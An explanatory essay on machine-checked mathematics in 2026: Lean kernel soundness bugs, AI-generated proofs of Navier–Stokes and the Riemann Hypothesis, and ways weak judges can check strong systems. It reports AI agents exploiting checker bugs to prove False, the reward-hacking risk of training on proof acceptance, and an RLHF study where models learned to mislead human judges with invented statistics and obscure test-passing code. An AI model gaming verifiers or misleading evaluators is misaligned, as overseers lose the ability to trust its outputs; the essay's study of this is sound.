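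Several people made Lean accept false theorems in the summer of 2026, usually by proving `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so a kernel that accepts a proof of `False` will accept a proof of any statement.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's code, produced with AI assistance, contained no `sorry`, but it relied on a bug in how Lean's kernel handled certain nested data types. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour later. This account comes from the team's August post-mortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes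 in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The security company Trail of Bits found a different bug that is easily confused with this one. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean can run some calculations as compiled code to save time, and that in one case the compiled code disagreed with Lean's own definition. If somebody asked for one byte of a text at an astronomically distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the whole text. Lean could therefore prove both that the result was empty and that it was not, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction in a few lines. The bug was not in the kernel, and the use of compiled code showed up as an extra axiom.

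Lean's developers fixed other faults in the same weeks. The release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), Lean 4.32.2 (2026) and Lean 4.33.1 (2026) describe the kernel bugs in this table:

| Bug | Where it was | What still caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 22 July | Kernel | Comparator |
| Kumar's, fixed 28 July | Kernel | nanoda, after a fix to a bug of its own |
| Trail of Bits' | Compiled code | The list of axioms |
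| Remembered comparisons, fixed 21 August | Kernel | nanoda |
| Test for propositions, fixed 21 August | Kernel and nanoda | Probably lean4lean |

The fault with remembered comparisons was subtle. To save time, the kernel remembered which expressions it had found to be equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it also counted A as equal to C. That inference is sound, but the kernel's direct test sometimes fails to recognise that two equal expressions are equal, so the answer for A and C could depend on which comparisons the kernel had made first. An AI agent at OpenAI used this inconsistency to construct two separate proofs of `False`.

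People are unlikely to trigger bugs like these by accident, because the false proofs needed specially crafted code. But if developers train an AI system by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its proof, the training will also reward it for finding a bug. So Lean's guide tells people to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs like malicious ones.

Independent kernels help, but less than they would if their faults were unrelated. Suppose each of two kernels accepts one false proof in a thousand. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But the bug in the last row of the table affected both Lean's kernel and nanoda, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit one fault in Lean and another in nanoda. The protection therefore depends on how differently the kernels work as well as how many there are.

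### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the motion of fluids. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations allow a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

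On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can speed up without limit while its total energy stays finite. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, which forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. The accompanying code, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, states the theorem for every positive viscosity, both in unlimited space and in a space that repeats. These two settings correspond to two of the four forms in which the Clay Institute will accept a solution.

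The written version is 166 pages long, and mathematicians had great trouble with it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complains that the paper doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to get any human understanding from it. But few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, because the Lean code compiled.

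The release was also hurried. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been nearing a solution with the help of AI, including OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI says it began work after hearing rumours of a solution. Buckmaster suspects it knew more about their approach than it has admitted, but OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. He then rushed out his own preliminary results, which he concedes are not very well written either. According to *Computational Complexity*, people now use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way others can follow.

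A month later, mathematicians learned that the Lean code had not checked the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain how this can happen using the school-level claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative if x is at least −1. They gave Astra a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. When x is 0, the expression equals 1 but the wrong factorisation gives −1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the factors corrected to (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true and Lean accepted the corrected proof, but the original proof was still wrong.

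They report two such mismatches in OpenAI's proof. The first concerns a bound on how much the solution of an equation can vary. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of a function in the equation. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5. The paper's bound is stronger because it requires fewer derivatives, so Lean has not verified it.

The Lean proof uses one more derivative than the paper because it adds up waves differently. Both arguments break the function into waves, each with a frequency k on a two-dimensional grid. Solving the equation can multiply a wave by about |k|, while each extra derivative allows one division by |k|. With the paper's four extra derivatives, the waves shrink like 1/|k|³. The number of grid points at distance n grows in proportion to n, so the total behaves like the sum of n × 1/n³, or 1/n², which is finite.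 The Lean proof instead used a general theorem in which the waves shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which takes a fifth derivative. The paper's version of this step looks plausible, but people wanted Lean to check such steps, and the Lean proof does not check this one.

The second mismatch is in an argument that two solutions of the equations must be identical. The Lean version and the paper bound the same quantity, but the Lean bound also depends on how sharply the difference between the two solutions varies from place to place. The Lean version also proves its bound differently, without using a theorem that the paper cites.

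Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper is correct, but they prove that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns the worst cases, and people can still compare one paper with one piece of code. Bastounis and colleagues found this comparison delicate and very slow by hand, but Astra described each mismatch in about three minutes when they pointed it to the right passage.

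OpenAI answered that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. If both are right, the theorem is as secure as before, but the 166-page paper is no better protected against error than any other paper that referees have not finished reading. Mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from it should check what Lean proved, because it may be a weaker lemma.

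### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more papers, on 372 open problems. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code. OpenAI soon retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. It also amended several others whose mistakes had invalidated their results, according to the mathematician Melissa Lee in an article that ACS (2026) republished. Buzzard still put the number of retractions at three on 12 November.

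Three retractions out of 722 papers is a low rate, but it is a poor guide to how many mistakes the papers contain if people cannot read them. Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read one on a favourite problem of his and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

The Lean code does not cover everything either, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem of the paper. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard has no reason to expect the remaining code to fail his tests, but nobody had finished applying them to many of the papers.

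Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, told Live Science that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly and emphasising the wrong things, and that AI has "broken that signal". He worried about wrong proofs that look convincing. The Navier–Stokes paper suggests that bad writing is also an unreliable sign of bad mathematics, since a terribly written paper may well contain a true theorem.

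Outsiders can at least run the tests when a company publishes its code. Later in October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another Millennium Prize Problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until OpenAI releases the proof, everyone else has to take its word that the model succeeded.

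### Proving that a program is correct

Lean can check programs in the same way as theorems. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used library for compressing files, from the programming language C into Lean. The translation passed zlib's test suite, and the AI system then proved a theorem about it. Leaving out some details, the theorem is:

```
if data is smaller than 1 GiB:
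    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

The proof shows that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns exactly the original, for every file below a size limit and at every compression level. Tests can confirm this only for the files that somebody tries. In a version that Lean (2026) presented in June, users choose the size limit themselves.

But a useless program could satisfy this theorem. If `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, the data would always survive the round trip, but no file would get smaller. The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the program runs, what it does with a damaged file, or whether other people's software can open the files it makes. The test suite may check some of these requirements. To prove them, somebody would have to state each one as another theorem.

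The specification states exactly what the program should achieve, and it is often much easier to read than the program. Amazon uses Lean to check Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. One of its theorems states that if any rule forbids a request, the system denies it, even if other rules permit it. A manager who has never programmed can decide whether that is what the company wants. However, Amazon's engineers proved the theorem about a model written in Lean, while the product is written in Rust. Every night they run about 100 million random tests to check whether the two still agree.

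De Moura expects AI to write proofs and draft specifications, but he thinks reading the formal statement and confirming that it is what you meant "remains the human job". That job can be hard even for small programs. The online shop charged members £52.80 for goods that cost everyone else £52, exactly as its three lines specified. A proof assistant could have exposed the mistake only if somebody had first thought to require that members never pay more than non-members for the same goods.

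## What have people learned from the machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis?

When Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, he published only Lean code, whereas OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with a paper, though one that was hard to read. By 21 November there was good reason to believe that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, but nobody, including Alpöge, could fully explain why it was true.

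### Counting primes

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, in a paper about how many prime numbers there are below a given number. Carl Friedrich Gauss had already found a formula that estimates this count. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives the formula's estimate for the primes below a million as about 78,627, while the true number is 78,498. The Riemann Hypothesis implies that the error always has at most roughly half as many digits as the number you are counting up to. For a million, the error could be at most about 550, and it is actually 129.

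Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function:

```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...
```

For ordinary numbers, this sum is finite only when s is greater than 1, but Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

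Each zero contributes a wave to the error in Gauss's estimate, and if the zero has real part r, the wave grows roughly like xʳ. When x is a trillion, x⁰·⁵ is a million but x⁰·⁶ is about 16 million, so a single zero with real part 0.6 would eventually allow much larger errors. Zeros off the line r = 0.5 come in pairs, one on each side, so the errors are smallest if every zero lies on the line.

Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are similar to the zeta function and are used to study how primes are distributed in evenly spaced sequences, such as the numbers that end in 7.

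### Seventeen million lines and no paper

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note that Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted on his website. The note includes a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge says he chose the direction. He had combined two ideas in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude towards a similar situation in the whole numbers.

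Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician as writing that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He was not yet an expert in the mathematics Claude used there. He based his description of those parts on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

The archive contained 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of code, with no comments. Volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it.

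Alpöge's note also mentioned a machine-written prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he had decided not to publish. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester said the length surprised him more than the claim itself. But on 23 November Alpöge apologised for the confusion and said the page count was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann : une blague ?* (2026). Business Standard quotes him as saying that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he had used the Lean code to "lengthmaxx". He thought the absurdly pedantic wording of the main theorem would give the joke away.

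The figure therefore doesn't show how many pages an explanation would need. Newspapers still kept repeating it, as did The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* in December.

The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the company clearly stood to gain from it. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive. But nobody had to trust him or his employer about the mathematics, because anyone with a large enough computer could run the code.

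### How others checked the code

Volunteers ran four tests on the archive, which Kevin Buzzard had proposed eight days before its release. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported the results on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing "full confidence" in the proof. The statement was the easiest part to check, since Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted definition of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

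Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an exported copy that contained only the proof, so that malicious code in Alpöge's files could not interfere.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks of the proof and reported them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules, and the independent kernel nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 declarations that the five main theorems depend on. He used Claude Code to check Claude's proof, which sounds circular, but he published the scripts so that others could repeat the checks.

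Andrew Sutherland of MIT documented another set of checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof. Sutherland put the chance that anything was "fishy" at approximately zero. Lean's kernel and nanoda had shared a bug as recently as August, but a false proof would now have to get past several more programs, written in different languages.

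On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had reportedly worked on it for nearly 12 years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as a 900-page draft written without AI. Masullo acknowledged that the draft was incomplete, with gaps in its logic, and released it in that state only because of Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians could read Masullo's draft, unlike Alpöge's code, but only the code was known to be right.

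### Length and difficulty

Alpöge wrote that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," and he expected that others could simplify the argument enormously. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted two shorter proofs of the same five theorems. Not counting comments and blank lines, the compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the readable edition about 300,000.

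The compact edition is 99.6 per cent shorter than the original. Rubinstein reported the next day that it had passed all his checks, including a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted it. He had to do that run without a sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with one.

At 200 lines an hour, somebody could read the compact edition in about ten working weeks instead of a whole career, but they might not understand it. The edition meant for readers is four times as long because it includes explanations and intermediate steps.

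Even a one-line proof can leave people with little insight. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Anyone can check the multiplication, but it doesn't show how he found the two numbers.

Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* argues that people have to understand a proof to shorten it. Its example is OpenAI's 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros stay some fixed distance from the line with real part 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says he has reduced the proof to half a page. If so, he has probably found out what makes it work.

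But the argument is less convincing when a machine does the shortening. Claude wrote both the new Lean code and its explanations, according to HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis*. Lean rejects any cut that breaks the proof, so a program can try thousands of cuts and keep the ones that work. Claude's revision went beyond tidying and may well have involved mathematical insight, but people can't learn that insight from the lower line count alone.

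Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a useful comparison because it is almost as long as Alpöge's first version. Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it has more than 13.4 million lines and was produced in 11 days. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it, and their first attempt failed when they lost track of the project. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, they succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of all the theorems, with a plain-language description of each.

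Those agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof. Their version works only for prime exponents of 17 and above, but earlier Lean work had dealt with the smaller ones. Number theorists had understood the argument for three decades, so anyone puzzled by part of the code could turn to the literature. Buzzard had been 99.9 per cent sure that the proof was right, and he wrote that mathematically the formalisation "tells us essentially nothing". He is continuing with his own formalisation, partly because he promised his funder a document that would help people explore the modern proof.

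One proof of more than 13 million lines added almost nothing to what mathematicians knew, while another of 17 million lines settled the most famous question in the subject. Nobody could have told from their lengths which proof had settled the question, or which one people already understood.

### The idea, as far as anyone can explain it

Alpöge described his argument as a descendant of one that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved a version of the Riemann Hypothesis for curves over finite fields, where arithmetic uses only finitely many numbers, as on a clock. His method limits how many solutions an equation can have by using a polynomial that equals zero many times over at every solution, as (x − 3)² equals zero twice at 3.

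A polynomial of degree 120 that isn't zero everywhere has at most 120 zeros, counting repeats. If it has a tenfold zero at each solution of the equation, the equation can have at most 12 solutions. This limit falls as the number of repeats at each solution grows relative to the degree.

Mathematicians find repeated zeros of a polynomial by differentiating it. They can't differentiate a whole number in the same way, but divisibility provides something similar. A positive whole number below a million is divisible by 2 at most 19 times, because 2²⁰ is more than a million. According to a summary of Rubinstein's explanation on the Czech technology site Root.cz, a central idea of the proof is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. This conflict leads to estimates that involve the exponent 1/2.

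Alpöge used a chain of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind, and each lift in the chain takes the place of one more repeat. He credited Claude with working out that the number of lifts should be about the square root of the length of the sum over primes. A sum up to a million would need about 1,000 lifts. This outline shows why Stepanov's method was a plausible model, but it leaves out nearly everything that makes the proof hard.

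Rubinstein is trying to explain more in a guide he is writing with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The version of 22 November has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses in classical language, but proves none of them outright. The Lean code proves the inequality, so this gap is no reason to doubt the theorem. But someone who reads the whole guide still won't know why the 13 hypotheses are true. Rubinstein calls it a work in progress, and one section lists what remains to be written up.

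Other attempts are longer. A project called rh-lean-roadmap has published 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has published 1,155. AI systems wrote much of both, and Root.cz reported at the start of December that no independent person had reviewed either in full.

On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of some other number systems. If people had worked out this extension themselves, it would be good evidence that they understood the method, because they would have predicted what happens when the setting changes. The extension also relies on three extra axioms, and somebody still has to confirm that these match the published theorems they are meant to represent.

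The clearest thing people have learned so far is a new proof of Pierre Deligne's theorem about finite fields, which Alpöge sketched in a footnote. The theorem belongs to the simpler setting that had guided Alpöge's work with Claude. Someone uploaded an expanded, AI-generated account of the footnote to Hexagon. Zhang (2026) thought that account was not well polished and wrote a clearer one, *On an elementary proof of Weil II*, without claiming originality. Mathematicians already had three proofs of the theorem, and now they have a fourth that they can read. Zhang cautions that "elementary" describes only the analytic core of the argument.

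People had also learned quickly from an earlier, weaker result. In August 2026 Alpöge and Furman showed that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line and are simple, meaning they don't repeat. Lamzouri had a new proof by September, and in October Knausgård raised the figure to 67.35 per cent, according to the references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026). The full hypothesis puts every zero on the line but doesn't settle whether they are all simple, so some of this work remains useful.

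### What proofs are for

Hardly anyone doubted that the Riemann Hypothesis was true. In March 2026 Terence Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians prize problems like it partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between existing kinds. Alpöge's proof seems to contain such a connection, between primes and theta functions, but so far people have only a rough idea of it.

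The American mathematician William Thurston gave the best-known statement of why this matters in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He measured mathematicians' success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics" (quoted in *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, The New Indian Express), not by whether they met a quota of theorems.

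In the 1970s, Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and other mathematicians left the field. Some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He concluded that he had given people theorems when they also wanted his way of thinking, and he tried harder to share it in his later work on geometry.

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists made a similar complaint about AI companies. In their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which others then absorbed through lectures, discussions and simpler proofs. The medallists fear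 that companies that treat these problems as benchmarks will produce solutions without the insight. More than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week.

People can learn from a problem even if they fail to solve it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, remembers trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. In Gowers (2026), *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, he describes taking the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those:

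```
1   8   27   64   125
  7   19   37   61
    12   18   24
       6    6
```

He discovered that taking repeated differences of consecutive nth powers always leads to a constant row of n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6), though he didn't prove the theorem. He could not have learned this from being told that the theorem was true.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". His reply in Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), argues that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as a proof, and that no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups either. He suggests that it may take many people working together to interpret what an AI system produces. Nguyen works for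 one of the companies concerned, but the work on the Riemann Hypothesis since November has rather resembled the collective effort he describes.

A certified truth can also be useful before anyone understands it. Large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, depend on the generalised hypothesis. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is guaranteed to be right only if the hypothesis holds. A later version needs at most about 106,000 rounds for a 100-digit number. That guarantee is now unconditional, and programmers can rely on it without knowing what a theta lift is.

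Number theorists have already started to rely on the code. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) cites Alpöge's Lean theorems by name, along with Sutherland's verification logs. Others have combined the proof with earlier Lean work to derive Robin's inequality, according to Maier. For every whole number n above 5,040, it gives this limit:

```
sum of the divisors of n < 1.781 × n × ln(ln n)
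```

The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, just above its limit of about 19,237, while those of 10,080 add up to 39,312, below its limit of about 39,878. The proof shows that the sum stays below its limit for every number larger than 5,040, which nobody could establish by checking numbers one at a time.

These gains are real but smaller than they look. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and since 2002 computer scientists have had a fast prime test that doesn't need it. The new theorems also cover only Dirichlet L-functions. In 1967 Christopher Hooley showed that infinitely many primes behave like 7, whose reciprocal, 0.142857..., repeats every six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7. But his argument assumes the hypothesis for other functions, so Alpöge's code doesn't remove the assumption.

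*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. It describes a team that was writing a Lean proof about the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions when a company, Math, Inc., produced one with AI. The team threw away the company's code because cleaning it up was more trouble than writing their own. People had not seriously doubted the theorem, so they needed a proof they could build on rather than confirmation that it was true. The paper accepts that the machine check mattered a great deal for the Navier–Stokes result, whose answer was not already known.

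By that standard, most of what mathematicians wanted from a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is still to come. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng goes further. In The Week, she compares the AI proof to a helicopter that flies to the top of Everest, a great achievement that has nothing to do with mountaineering. Her comparison suits people who value the process of working out a proof, but the AI proof would satisfy someone who only needs the result.

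### The Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. According to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, a qualifying journal must first publish the solution, which must then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge has published code on his website but no paper, so the two years have presumably not begun.

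The prize rules do not mention AI. They allow the institute to divide the prize among several people, but Claude cannot receive a share. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, says the rules come from "a pre-AI era" and the institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If a journal published a full account in 2027, the institute could award the prize in 2029 at the earliest.

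## Can a judge check an answer it could not have found?

Nobody proved the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years, but volunteers checked Alpöge's proof by machine in a day. So a judge, meaning the person or weaker program that decides whether a stronger system's answer is right, does not always need to be able to find that answer. The volunteers could use a proof assistant because the hypothesis has an exact formal statement. Most questions that people put to AI systems don't have one, so judges need other ways to catch a wrong answer.

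### Finding and checking

A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a couple of minutes by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. The difference grows with the size of the grid, because checking only requires looking at every square a few times, while the time that known methods need to solve the hardest grids grows far faster. Computer scientists use the name NP for problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check once somebody supplies a solution. Nobody has proved that any of these problems lacks a quick method of solution.

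A program can prove that a sudoku has a solution by showing a finished grid, but it can't use a grid to prove that a sudoku has no solution. Similarly, in the problem about colouring Pythagorean triples, an easily checked colouring proved one half of the result, while the proof of the other half took a 200-terabyte record. Judges who can only read what a system writes may have far too much to read, but being able to ask the system questions may reduce that to very little.

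### Two graphs and a hidden coin

Two graphs count as the same if somebody can move the dots of one around, with the lines still attached, until it looks like the other. A list of which dot goes where is enough to show that two graphs are the same. Showing that they differ looks much harder, because there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to match up the dots of two 50-dot graphs, and all of them have to fail.

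In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a judge to check that two graphs differ without trying any of the matchings. Suppose graph A is a ring of six dots and graph B is two separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, and every dot has two lines. The judge then questions the stronger system, called the prover:

1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
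2. The judge redraws the chosen graph with its dots shuffled at random, and shows the prover only the new drawing.
3. The prover says whether the drawing came from A or B.

If the graphs differ, a capable prover always gets this right. Here it only has to check whether the drawing is in one piece or two. But if A and B were the same graph drawn differently, a shuffled copy of A would look exactly like a shuffled copy of B, and the drawing would contain no information about the coin. Even an infinitely powerful prover would then be right only half the time. Its chance of getting 20 answers right in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

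Even when the graphs have a thousand dots, the judge only has to toss coins and shuffle. The judge has to keep the coin tosses secret, because a prover that could see them would pass every round whether or not the graphs differed. The judge ends up confident that the graphs differ without learning how they differ, so it can verify the result without understanding it.

### How far questioning can reach

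In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved exactly which problems a judge can check like this. His theorem, usually written IP = PSPACE, is that two sets of problems are the same. IP, short for interactive proof, is the set of yes-or-no problems for which a fast judge can check a prover's answer by asking randomised questions, with a tiny chance of error. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took longer than the age of the universe. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

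The method turns a claim into algebra, where it is very hard for a prover to keep a lie consistent. As a very small example, suppose a judge wants to know how many ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1 make "x or y" true. The formula g(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, so the answer is the sum of its values over the four settings, which is 3.

Now suppose the prover claims 4. The judge asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) written as a formula in x. The true formula gives a total of 3, so the prover has to send a false one that gives 4:

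```
true formula:    x + 1     at x = 0 and x = 1:  1 + 2 = 3
false formula:  2x + 1     at x = 0 and x = 1:  1 + 3 = 4
```

The judge picks a random value, such as x = 10, and calculates g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 10 + 1 = 11. The false formula gives 21, so the judge knows it is wrong. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the judge picks from a million values, a false formula has at most one chance in a million of passing.

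With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many for the judge to add up. Instead, the judge replaces one variable per round with a random number. If the prover makes a false claim in one round, it almost always has to make another in the next. After the last round, only a single value of the formula is left, which the judge can calculate directly.

The theorem has two conditions that limit its use. Somebody has to state the problem precisely enough to turn it into algebra, which nobody can do for "Is this medicine safe?" The prover also needs enormous computing power in the general case. In the 100-variable example, an honest prover may have to add up 2⁹⁹ terms for each value of x to send its first formula. Shamir's proof that the judge can be weak doesn't show that anyone will ever build a prover strong enough to answer.

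### What happens when people just approve the answers

When a question has no formal statement, AI developers often ask people which answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a program learns to imitate people's ratings, and developers then train a language model to get higher scores from that program. This improves the model's answers only as far as people can tell good ones from bad.

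Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when they can't. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Then 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. For the passages, the researchers tried two reward programs, one based on general chatbot ratings and one on ratings for this particular task. In all three cases, people approved more of the output after training, but it was hardly any more often correct:

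| Training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task ratings | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained on the task ratings, people misjudged 58.5 per cent of its answers, which is worse than guessing at random. They used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they had not become lazier.

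The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people mostly wrote simple tests when they judged programs. It learned to write programs that were harder to read but still passed the students' tests. One wrong program passed all the students' tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but it usually failed the first test a student wrote.

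Both models were small even for 2024, and the judges had little time. But Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was correct, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. A method that looks inside the network had detected deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these programs.

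### Debate

More time would help a hurried judge find a flaw in an answer, but not a judge who lacks the ability to find it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI system look for the flaw. In their method, called debate, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which one wins.

For example, suppose two programs disagree about the total of 1,000 numbers. The first gives 51,240, the second says this is wrong, and the judge has no time to add them all up. The judge asks the first program for the totals of the first 500 numbers and the last 500. These have to add up to 51,240, so if that total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too. The second program picks a half to dispute, and the first splits it again. After ten rounds they disagree about one number, which the judge can look up in the list,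 so an honest program wins whether it gave the total or disputed it.

In theory, debate is about as powerful as Shamir's questioning. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) reports that debates can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem. The judge doesn't need random questions, because the opponent has a reason to look for lies. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect only a very small part of what the debaters write.

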